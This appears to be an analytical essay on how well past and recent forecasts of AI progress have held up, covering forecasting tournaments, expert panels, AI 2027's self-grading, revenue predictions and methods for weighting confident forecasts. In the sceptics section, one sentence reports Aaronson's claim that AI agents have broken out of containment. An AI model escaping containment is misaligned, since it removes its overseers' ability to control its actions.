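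Counting years avoids this problem, but the rule also assumes that every year has the same unknown chance of success. In 1961 Minsky thought it possible, though doubtful, that an IBM 704 computer with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. A 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times as fast as that machine. If human-level AI needs far more computing power than anyone had in 1961, failure was certain in the 1960s and is almost no evidence about the chance of success in 2027.

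Assuming that past patterns will continue doesn't settle which pattern to extend. AI has improved for decades while remaining below human level. Both patterns can continue indefinitely only if progress levels off at or below human level, and that depends on facts about AI, not on how long either pattern has lasted.

### Past false alarms

Some people make a parallel argument against warnings that AI could be dangerous. They say past alarms about technology proved false, so this one is probably false too. In a 2023 debate, the AI researcher Yann LeCun said that Socrates opposed writing, that the Catholic Church opposed the printing press, and that people once thought passengers couldn't breathe on a fast train. The investor Marc Andreessen makes a similar case in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, starting with the myth of Prometheus and the gift of fire.

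Critics reply that these examples suffer from survivorship bias. Writing, printing and trains are on the list because they turned out to be safe. Warnings that airships were too dangerous for mass transport were right, as were warnings about certain pesticides and food additives, so nobody cites them as needless panic. A list of safe technologies can't show how often warnings are wrong, and for the same reason a list of dangerous ones can't show that AI is dangerous.

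A better version of the argument is that few technologies are simply safe or unsafe from the start. Early engines often caught fire, and engineers made them safer by learning from the accidents. This is a reason to expect AI to become safer too, provided that people can recover from its failures and correct them. Those who fear an AI catastrophe deny that people could do this, and accidents with engines do little to show who is right.

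*Memetic Judo #1* accepts that "doomsday prophets have always been wrong" is a legitimate induction, but a weak one, because a prediction of human extinction can come true only once, and nobody would be left to record it. People who look back on their own history will therefore find only false alarms, whether the past risks were small or large.

Will Petillo, who contributed a passage to *Memetic Judo #1*, adds that most doomsday predictions have been religious, and that the few with broad expert support have a better record. His examples include the hole in the ozone layer and nuclear war, which he thinks were real dangers that people averted by acting on the warnings. Petillo compiled his list from memory, and counting averted disasters as successful predictions is generous, since anyone whose prediction fails can say that the warning prevented the disaster. Ozone is his strongest case,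 because scientists had measured the damage before governments agreed to stop it.

### Confidence and expertise

The old predictions are better evidence about forecasters than about AI. Minsky was "convinced" and Moravec "confident", and Dreyfus was just as sure that digital computers could never handle natural language. Good was also wrong in 1965, but his mistake was less serious because he had allowed for the possibility. A few famous cases can't show that confident people are usually wrong, but they do show that a leading researcher's certainty is a poor substitute for an argument.

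Expertise was no better a guide to dates. Armstrong and colleagues write that the founders of AI who proposed the 1956 workshop should, by all reasonable measures, have been far more reliable than Dreyfus, an outsider to the field, but they were "wildly inaccurate". They also asked volunteers to check the predictions that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had published in 1999. The predictions were surprisingly good, but Kurzweil's own assessment of them was very inaccurate, which is a reason to have other people score a forecaster's predictions.

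Muehlhauser thinks he might well have believed the early optimists if he had spent fewer than 15 hours on the subject, mostly talking to people like Simon and Minsky. After more than 40 hours, he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce, although he admits that hindsight makes this hard to know. Shannon gave specific reasons for his doubts in 1961, saying that computers were bad at recognising patterns and that nobody could describe the brain in enough detail for a machine to imitate it. Anyone could have checked both claims then, without waiting to see whose predicted date was right.

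## Whose forecasts of AI progress since 2021 came closest?

Simon, Minsky and Dreyfus rarely gave probabilities, so people can still argue about how wrong they were. Since 2021, several organisations have asked large groups for numerical forecasts about AI, with a rule for settling each question, and many of those questions now have answers.

### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions about threats to humanity, such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI, and tried to persuade each other. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known outcomes.

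Four of those outcomes concerned AI's abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
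| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups did badly. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.95 and the experts' was 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. The four outcomes were not independent, because a better language model tends to do better on all of them. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have put the chance of all four at about 1 in 32,000, and the experts' at 1 in 500. If they always occurred together, the chance would be 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts, and the results would favour the experts by a likelihood ratio of only 3.7.

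The participants overestimated progress in climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. So general pessimism about technology doesn't explain the low forecasts for AI.

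In both fields the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did. This made the experts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate, and the two groups were almost equally accurate over all the questions. The AI experts may have known something that the superforecasters didn't. Or perhaps people expect a lot from whatever technology they work on, and AI happened to advance quickly.

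Superforecasters and experts did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat the "no change" rule, but not that it beat the trend rule. The simple rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Their success over all 38 questions therefore doesn't show that extending a trend would have predicted the Olympiad gold.

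The correlations between participants' accuracy on these short-run questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, so accuracy did not show whose views about the distant future to trust, as the organisers had hoped it would. The next questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

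### Benchmark scores in 2025 and 2026

People who already expected fast progress did much better over a single year. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast AI benchmark scores for the end of the year, and 421 responded. Most had some experience in AI, usually less than five years of it, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

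| Benchmark | Best score beforehand | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Some respondents expected SWE-Bench scores to rise quickly because AI companies train their models for that kind of task. They were right about the training, but scores still did not reach 90%. On Cybench, many respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might alarm people.

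Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. Epoch AI points out that someone can predict high scores and still doubt that they mean much for real work. So a year of accurate benchmark forecasts can't show which group is right about the 2030s, just as the tournament couldn't show whose fears about 2100 were reasonable.

The respondents also compare well with a more distinguished group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute started LEAP in 2025 and puts new questions to the same people every few months. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts and finds that the vast majority of their forecasts are for much slower progress than AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence imply.

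Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, joined the panel in August 2025. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares the panel's forecasts with what happened. Todd had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most panellists expected. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. AI Digest's readers had predicted the 2025 score almost exactly. Months after they did so, LEAP's experts predicted a lower score for the end of 2026.

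The panel also underestimated AI's progress in programming. Todd's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test based on programming contests, was 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast from experts, superforecasters or the public. AI scored 53% a year before that date. Most panellists expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

Forecasters were sometimes wrong about what AI could already do. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would match a top team of human virologists on a test. According to the blog Daily Planet, the median biologist said 2030 and the median forecaster 2034. OpenAI's o3, which was already available, performed at that level when the researchers gave it the test. Testing the current model would have corrected this kind of mistake without any theory of how trends behave.

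At least one LEAP figure that looks like a plain probability is a forecast of the panel's later opinion. The question described possible futures and asked what share of the panel would later choose each as the closest match to 2030. The average expert answered 23% for "rapid" progress. An expert who thought rapid progress almost impossible could still give that answer if they expected about a quarter of their colleagues to disagree. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute first reported the figure as an unqualified probability and reworded it after the writer titotal and others objected.

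### Mathematics, which almost nobody saw coming

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians had solved only one by 2024. That December, AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and their median forecast for when AI would solve a comparable unsolved problem was about 2054.

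It took less than two years. Todd recounts that in September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. A computer can check the proof line by line, and the checks confirmed it.

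Researchers with a median forecast of 2054 could still have given success in 2026 a small chance. Someone who gives AI the same chance of succeeding each year, and a 50% chance over 30 years, gives it about 4.5% over the first two. That is still a bad forecast, but it's much less absurd than a 28-year error suggests.

LEAP asked its experts about the same milestone between 18 August and 15 September 2025, and also counted AI that only "substantially" assisted a human. The median expert gave it a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). The experts disagreed widely. Sarma and colleagues note that for 2040, a quarter of them gave at least 81% and another quarter gave 30% or less. Todd estimated 7% by the end of 2027, which he calls "woefully off". He had thought there might be a bigger gap between answering hard questions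 with known answers and having new ideas.

A small play-money market did better than the experts. In July 2025, traders on *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* gave a 55% chance to a solution between 2025 and 2029. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median of 17 forecasters was December 2035. Some of the difference between the forecasts comes from the wording of the questions. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and the solution to be published in a peer-reviewed journal. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't count, because Alpöge guided the work.

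Wording has also moved the researchers' other forecasts by decades. In the 2023 wave of the same survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2047, thirteen years earlier than the date from the previous year's survey. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2116. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so answers nearly 70 years apart can't both express a settled view.

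Mathematicians were as surprised as the AI researchers. After OpenAI announced a large batch of further results on 6 October 2026, Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected responses. Tim Santens wrote that he had thought one of the results, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, "was complete science fiction". These reactions make it harder to blame the failed forecasts on AI researchers' ignorance of mathematics, although they aren't forecasts themselves.

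Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show how uneven the surprise was. In January, Cotra named an easier task (80% likely by the end of the year) and a harder one (20% likely) in each of five areas. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives Cotra's own scoring in August, with help from two AI models:

- **Maths.** AI had solved the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad, the easier task. The harder one was to write a paper fit for a top journal. AI had found the necessary mathematics, but some readers doubted that it could explain the work well enough.
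- **Games.** A Claude model finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours. No AI had matched a strong human player after 50 hours of a newer card game.
- **Logistics.** Whether AI could organise a child's birthday party was unclear, and it was far from organising a wedding.

Video was roughly on track and game design was a little ahead. Overall, Cotra thought AI was passing these milestones 30% to 50% faster than expected. Cotra had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, and suspected that this also made them easier for AI to do.

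### How AI 2027's authors graded it

Unlike LEAP's experts, the AI Futures Project mostly overestimated AI progress. Its best-known work, *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which AI companies automate programming in early 2027 and build superintelligence by the end of that year. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, also wrote the 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like", whose predictions *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* called "generally very impressive".

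In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the AI 2027 scenario's numbers for 2025 with the real ones in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each prediction, they estimated a pace multiplier, which is 1 if progress is on schedule and 0.5 if it is half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario appeared, and the scenario had leading companies reaching $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, taking six months instead of two, which is about a third of the predicted pace.

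When the authors combined the multipliers by category, actual progress came out at 58% to 66% of the predicted pace, and their headline figure was roughly 65%. Treating every prediction separately would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered this a worse measure. It is somewhat reassuring that, in grading their own work, they preferred the method that made it look less accurate.

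Two of the individual grades depended on judgement. The first was for time horizons, where the original graph contained an error. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central run of the model at the scenario's pace, but only 0.66 times as fast as the published curve. Readers in 2025 saw the published curve, so 0.66 is the fairer grade. The second was for "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up software research. Replying to a critique on the blog Second Thoughts, one author explained that nobody can observe uplift directly and that its low grade came mostly from a revised estimate of its level in April 2025.

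Later data raised the estimate. Preliminary analysis in July 2026 put progress at about 75% of the scenario's pace, and in August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. At 75%, the 33 months from publication to the end of 2027 would become 44, which moves the scenario's superintelligence to the end of 2028. This calculation assumes that the same multiplier applies to the whole scenario, including the parts that haven't begun.

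These grades are also a weaker test of the authors' beliefs than they seem. Todd notes that *AI 2027* described the outcome its authors thought most likely, not their median forecast. When some possible outcomes involve long delays, the most likely date comes before the median. The authors should therefore have expected progress to be somewhat slower than in the scenario.

The authors also judged that their qualitative predictions held up well. They had written that agents in 2025 would be "impressive in theory" but unreliable in practice and would struggle to attract users, which was more accurate than what some company leaders were saying at the time.

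There is less evidence so far of how accurate Aschenbrenner's essay was. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard on the Effective Altruism Forum named after the essay, graded eight of the essay's major predictions after two years. Three were on track, two were open and two were too early to grade. The prediction that open-source models would fade was clearly wrong.

### Revenue and the wider economy

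Even optimistic forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue. Readers surveyed by AI Digest expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together to reach $16 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI thinks the outdated starting figure in the survey explains only part of the error. Many respondents extrapolated two- to threefold annual growth, but revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

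*AI 2027* came closest on revenue for 2025, forecasting $18 billion for the leading company when OpenAI had about $20 billion. Its forecast of $38 billion for September 2026 was far too low, since Todd puts Anthropic's figure at around $65 billion. On most other measures, the scenario predicted faster progress than occurred.

LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined revenue by the end of 2026, and Todd says the two passed $100 billion in July. That claim holds up even though journalists reported in October that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion lower than earlier figures had suggested (AI Forecast Ledger, *The Wire*, 2026). Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter and OpenAI took in $10 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). Together, that is $108 billion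 at an annual rate.

Forecasters can also overcorrect. Todd's own median forecast for the frontier companies' combined revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion. With OpenAI's revenue hardly growing in the autumn, this looks much too high.

People who expected little effect on the wider economy have been right so far. Todd wrote in March 2025 that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while", and most forecasters agreed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (November 2026) that American output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, at the low end of its recent range. Public concern also grew less than AI Digest's readers expected. They predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem by the end of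 2025, but about 0.6% did.

AI use at work has spread a little faster than most LEAP panellists expected. They thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%. But *The Wire* describes a study in which AI agents helped programmers write more code without finishing more software, because people still had to review all the code. A forecaster could therefore have predicted AI's programming ability correctly and still been badly wrong about how much software would ship.

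### Company leaders and sceptics

Company leaders made some of the boldest forecasts, and the best-known ones did not come true as originally stated. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. In October 2025 the best AI agent scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, which is hard to reconcile with his forecast.

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) records that this hadn't happened by September. By late 2026, though, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. Amodei predicted the direction of change correctly, at least for companies like his own, but he expected it to happen sooner and more widely than it did.

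Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss. The forecast was a poor guide to 2025, but no outcome could strictly refute it because Altman wrote "may".

The Ledger also counts as a miss Hinton's 2016 remark that it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outdo radiologists within five years. Like the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions, it judges the remark by the number of radiologists rather than by how well software reads scans. In the United States, that number rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024.

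The Ledger had settled five forecasts by September 2026 and judged four of them wrong. It collects "the loudest public predictions", so its low success rate is unsurprising and doesn't represent forecasters in general. The one success was Eliezer Yudkowsky's, in a disagreement with his fellow AI safety researcher Paul Christiano about whether AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. Yudkowsky had put the chance at 16% or more and Christiano at 8%, so Yudkowsky's forecast was better by a likelihood ratio of at least two, though he hadn't predicted that AI would win.

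Sceptics made similar mistakes in the other direction. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the kind of mathematical progress that arrived the following year. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, called the forecast "pure fantasy". In March 2022, a year before GPT-4, Marcus had published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". The title gives no date or measure, so it is almost as hard to score as Altman's forecast, which used the word "may".

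Aaronson (2026), a theoretical computer scientist, recalls in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that twenty years ago even conservative colleagues would have named AI agents breaking out of containment and AI solving a Millennium problem as warning signs. Both have now happened, and he objects to sceptics who respond by naming some new feat that would really change their minds.

This complaint is fair against anyone who named the test and then ignored the result, but not against someone who always thought reliability in ordinary work mattered more than theorems. Optimists also ignore results when they quietly replace a date that has passed with a later one.

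### Todd's comparison

Todd draws the most sweeping conclusion from this record, that almost everyone underestimated AI over the 18 months to October 2026. He thinks superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts somewhat less. He sees company leaders as the main exception and thinks they were "only a little" too optimistic.

The Forecasting Research Institute wrote the LEAP questions and collected the answers before anyone knew the outcomes, so Todd couldn't tailor them to his argument. But he did choose which questions to present, and he graded his own forecasts. Of the formal forecasts he discusses, three fell within his stated ranges and two were much too low. He also graded some looser statements from March 2025, judging about three to be on track and three or four too slow.

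Admitting mistakes usually makes an author more credible, but Todd's admissions also help his case, because every forecast that proved too slow is another example of people underestimating AI. He has a stake in that conclusion because he argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. That doesn't make his figures wrong, and the tournament's results, which he had no part in, also suggest that people underestimated AI.

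Todd is much more generous to company leaders. He says that readers would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. By the standard he applies to everyone else, a forecast is bad if the event takes three times as long as predicted. *AI 2027* got a grade of 65% for being about one and a half times too fast, and on the same scale a six-month promise that takes 18 months gets 33%. Todd's rule would also mean that Musk's forecast couldn't be counted as wrong until 2029, because Musk allowed 20 months and three times that is five years.

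The comparison also covers one short period of unusually fast progress. Anyone who expected fast progress would have done well on most of the questions at once, so their success may owe a lot to luck. In a wider collection of notable predictions for 2025 alone, most were too optimistic. The evidence supports Todd's conclusion well for maths, programming and revenue, but much less well for "AI progress" as a whole.

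Todd's explanation of his errors is probably the most useful part. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would continue or progress would return to its older, slower rate, so many of his forecasts were about halfway between the two. They were too low because the faster trend held. Someone with the same evidence who had simply extended the faster trend would have scored better.

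## How much weight should a confident forecast get?

Readers of a confident forecast usually already have an estimate from a trend line or a base rate. How far the forecast should move that estimate depends on how often the forecaster predicts such events when they later happen, compared with when they don't.

### The odds method

The calculation takes three steps:

1. Choose a baseline probability p for the event and convert it to odds, p/(1 − p).
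2. Estimate how often this person says "yes" when such an event follows, and how often when it doesn't. The first figure divided by the second is the likelihood ratio.
3. Multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio and convert the result back, using odds/(1 + odds).

Suppose the trend gives a 40% chance that AI will pass some test next year, or odds of 0.67. A forecaster then predicts that it will. This forecaster says "yes" in 80% of cases where the event follows and in 50% of cases where it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. Multiplying the odds by 1.6 gives 1.07, or a probability of about 52%.

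Other forecasters move the same 40% baseline by different amounts:

| Forecaster | "Yes" when it follows | "Yes" when it doesn't | After a "yes" | After a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one above | 80% | 50% | 52% | 21% |
| Always says "yes" | 100% | 100% | 40% | – |
| Always says "no" | 0% | 0% | – | 40% |
| Nearly always says "no" | 20% | 5% | 73% | 36% |

A forecaster who always says "yes" gives readers no reason to change their estimates, and neither does one who always says "no". A permanent sceptic may have a good record through a decade of slow progress, but would have said the same things in a decade of fast progress. If a sceptic occasionally says "yes", that rare answer should change readers' estimates a lot, though the usual "no" should barely change them.

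Nobody has these percentages for most people who talk about AI. Uncertainty about the forecaster pulls the likelihood ratio towards 1. If there is an even chance that the person in the first row always says "yes", the two rates become 90% and 75%, the ratio falls to 1.2, and a "yes" raises a 40% probability to only 44%.

The same reasoning applies to the many forecasts given as probabilities, with the forecaster's calibration in place of the two rates. If events that someone calls 90% likely have happened 60% of the time, that person's next 90% forecast on a similar question should be treated as roughly 60%. Sounding sure is not evidence by itself, since some people sound sure about everything.

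The method is easiest to misuse when the forecast and the baseline rest on the same evidence, such as a single trend line. Forecasters can also share evidence with each other, as when they have all read the same report. Three independent "yes" answers, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.6, would raise a probability of 40% to 73%, but three people repeating one argument should raise it only to 52%.

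### Where Kokotajlo's 2021 forecasts held up

A likelihood ratio taken from one kind of question may not suit another. The best test case is "What 2026 Looks Like", which Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It told a story for each year up to 2026, and he reviewed it in an interview with Clara Collier. These are some of its main claims:

| Forecast in 2021 | Outcome |
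|---|---|
| Language models would write "notes to self" before answering, then work in teams | Right |
| By 2023, revenue would repay training runs costing over $100 million | Right |
| The largest training run of 2024 would take about 5×10²⁵ operations | About right |
| 2026 would be the age of the AI assistant | Right |
| The United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 | Right, but it did so in late 2022 |
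| New factories would ease the chip shortage in 2024 | Wrong |
| AI agents would learn by playing games such as Diplomacy | Wrong |
| AI propaganda would surge | Mostly wrong |
| The internet would split into ideological camps with separate technology | Wrong |

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* graded 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024. Its yearly figures add up to 19 right, 9 partly right and 7 wrong (the printed totals are slightly off). Accuracy fell for later years, from 7 of 9 fully right for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. The grader spent about an hour on it and relied mostly on intuition, which led to at least one questionable judgment. The grader listed the claim that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models among the most impressive predictions, but the interviewer in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) points out that companies did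 train some bigger ones.

Kokotajlo says he reached his technical forecasts by asking what the obvious next step was once a technology existed. For example, if a model can predict text, someone will train it to chat, and then to write out its reasoning. He also says he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years". The method works less well for forecasting propaganda, because a technology can make something possible without anyone wanting to do it on a large scale. He had assumed that technology companies would moderate political speech more and more heavily and that conservatives would build their own internet in response, but the companies largely stopped moderating it, and some changed sides.

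He is also less sure than his critics that the propaganda forecast failed. People who run bot farms don't publish their results, so he thinks the effect could be anything from negligible to as large as he predicted. Political forecasts may look worse partly because they are harder to grade.

### Nardo's argument

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, concludes from this pattern that people with good records on AI are losing their edge in forecasting. ("Alpha" is an investor's word for an edge over the market.) They earned those records by taking straight lines on logarithmic charts seriously when AI's future depended mostly on technology. It now depends increasingly on politics, geopolitics, the economy and culture. No chart shows how the public will respond to an AI accident, or whether tension over Taiwan will interrupt the supply of chips.

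*AI 2027* offers some support, since it predicted that China would centralise its AI companies and computing power by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with each other. According to *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), Aschenbrenner's clearest miss was his prediction that open-source models would fade, and this miss also matters most for the geopolitical part of his essay.

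The pattern is less clear than Nardo's list suggests. The list leaves out technical misses that Kokotajlo concedes, such as the chip factories and the game-playing agents. It also leaves out the export controls, a geopolitical forecast that he got right apart from the date, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026) judged 27 of the AI 2027 scenario's 53 predictions to be confirmed, ahead or on track, and found that relations between AI companies and the American defence department had developed earlier than the scenario predicted. The evidence for a difference between technical and political accuracy comes from only two or three forecasters, so it is suggestive at best.

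Nardo also argues that forecasts are becoming less precise. Kokotajlo wrote his 2021 essay alone over a weekend, looking five years ahead, and told a single story. *AI 2027* took a team months of modelling and looked only about two years ahead, but it gave wide probability distributions and two endings. This difference is weak evidence that the future has become harder to predict. Kokotajlo's story was precise only because he chose one possible future to describe, and he never expected all of it to happen. Publishing a distribution may just be better practice.

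The argument still holds for conditional forecasts. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, and Nardo observes that its modelling takes the political response as given. Suppose the group gives a milestone a 55% chance by some date on that assumption, and there is a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it. The overall probability is then 0.55 × 0.8, or 44%. A forecaster can be excellent at estimating the 55% and have no special insight into the 20%, so it makes sense to ask someone else about the chance of a slowdown. Superforecasters badly underestimated AI, but most of their proven skill is in short-range questions about world politics.

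### How the AI Futures Project moved its dates

Kokotajlo's group has changed its mind in public several times since *AI 2027*:

| When | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The scenario has AI automating its own research and reaching superintelligence in 2027 |
| September 2025 | Kokotajlo argues that AGI could arrive by 2029 |
| Around January 2026 | His median for the Automated Coder is late 2029 |
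| April 2026 | That median moves to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Dates get slightly earlier, and he gives even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 |

The rows don't all describe the same milestone, so the table shows the direction of each change better than its size. Even in April 2025, Astral Codex Ten subtitled its introduction to the scenario "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The September date comes from *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, an interview with Luisa Rodriguez.

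In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues shortened their estimate of the doubling time for time horizons, partly because new models had stayed on the fast trend. In August, Lifland and colleagues moved away from time horizons. They couldn't say which horizon would be long enough for an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would be. They preferred to use AI's uplift to programmers' speed. They extrapolate doublings of the amount above 1, so an uplift of 1.5 becomes 2 after one doubling and 3 after two. Their forecast dates hardly changed, and the group felt "somewhat more confident".

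The November revision followed METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7, a figure that was very unlikely under their August model. They reckon this is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Applying the same conversion to the ends of METR's range gives speed-ups of about 1.2 and 2.4, which means that a large revision depends heavily on one uncertain estimate.

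Forecasters can reasonably revise often, since keeping the old date after getting new evidence means ignoring that evidence. But the revisions should have no predictable direction. Anyone who expects to lower an estimate next quarter should lower it now. The group moved its dates later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, which looks reasonable over the two years together. Three consecutive moves to earlier dates look more predictable, though three are too few to establish a pattern.

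In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the November changes were overdue. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their acceleration for months, and he asks what people expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to find. He agrees with the direction of the changes but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and he worries that some people are now overreacting.

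There is also a test for overreaction. If a well-calibrated forecaster starts at probability p, the squared changes in the forecast, including the final move to 0 or 1 when the outcome is known, add up to p(1 − p) on average. For a first forecast of 30%, that is 0.21. Someone who goes from 30% to 70%, back to 30% and up to 70% again has already reached 0.48. This can happen once by chance, but someone whose totals are regularly that high is overreacting to news. A well-calibrated forecaster who never revises before the outcome is known also averages p(1 − p), because the whole change comes at the end, so passing the test doesn't show that a forecaster is learning anything.

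Frequent revision makes a forecaster's track record harder to judge. Kokotajlo has at various times named 2027, 2028 and 2029, so if AI automates research in any of those years, an admirer can find a version that was right. A fair score would average all the versions, weighting each by how long it stood. For a decision today, only the latest forecast and the reasons for it matter.

### Should every forecast move earlier?

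Since most forecasters have recently expected slower AI progress than occurred, a reader might move their dates earlier. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI's progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. Some of the experts Alexander spoke to don't think there is anything to fix.

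The proposed correction, moving forecasters' dates earlier, is itself an induction from their past errors, and it works only if the causes of those errors persist. Todd had hedged between the faster trend and the older one, and he hadn't appreciated that on a steady logarithmic trend a score going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one going from 10% to 20%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved. A reader who now moves his dates earlier is correcting the same mistakes a second time.

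The correction also has to suit the forecaster. By April 2025 there was ample evidence that people underestimated AI, but a reader who moved the dates in *AI 2027* earlier for that reason would have made them less accurate, since Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress in 2025 was slower than the scenario. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes a similar case, in which there were reasonable arguments that rapid growth in reinforcement learning might bring time horizons of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours. Time horizons doubled about every 135 days that year, roughly 50% faster than the historical rate of every 210 days, but there was no great jump.

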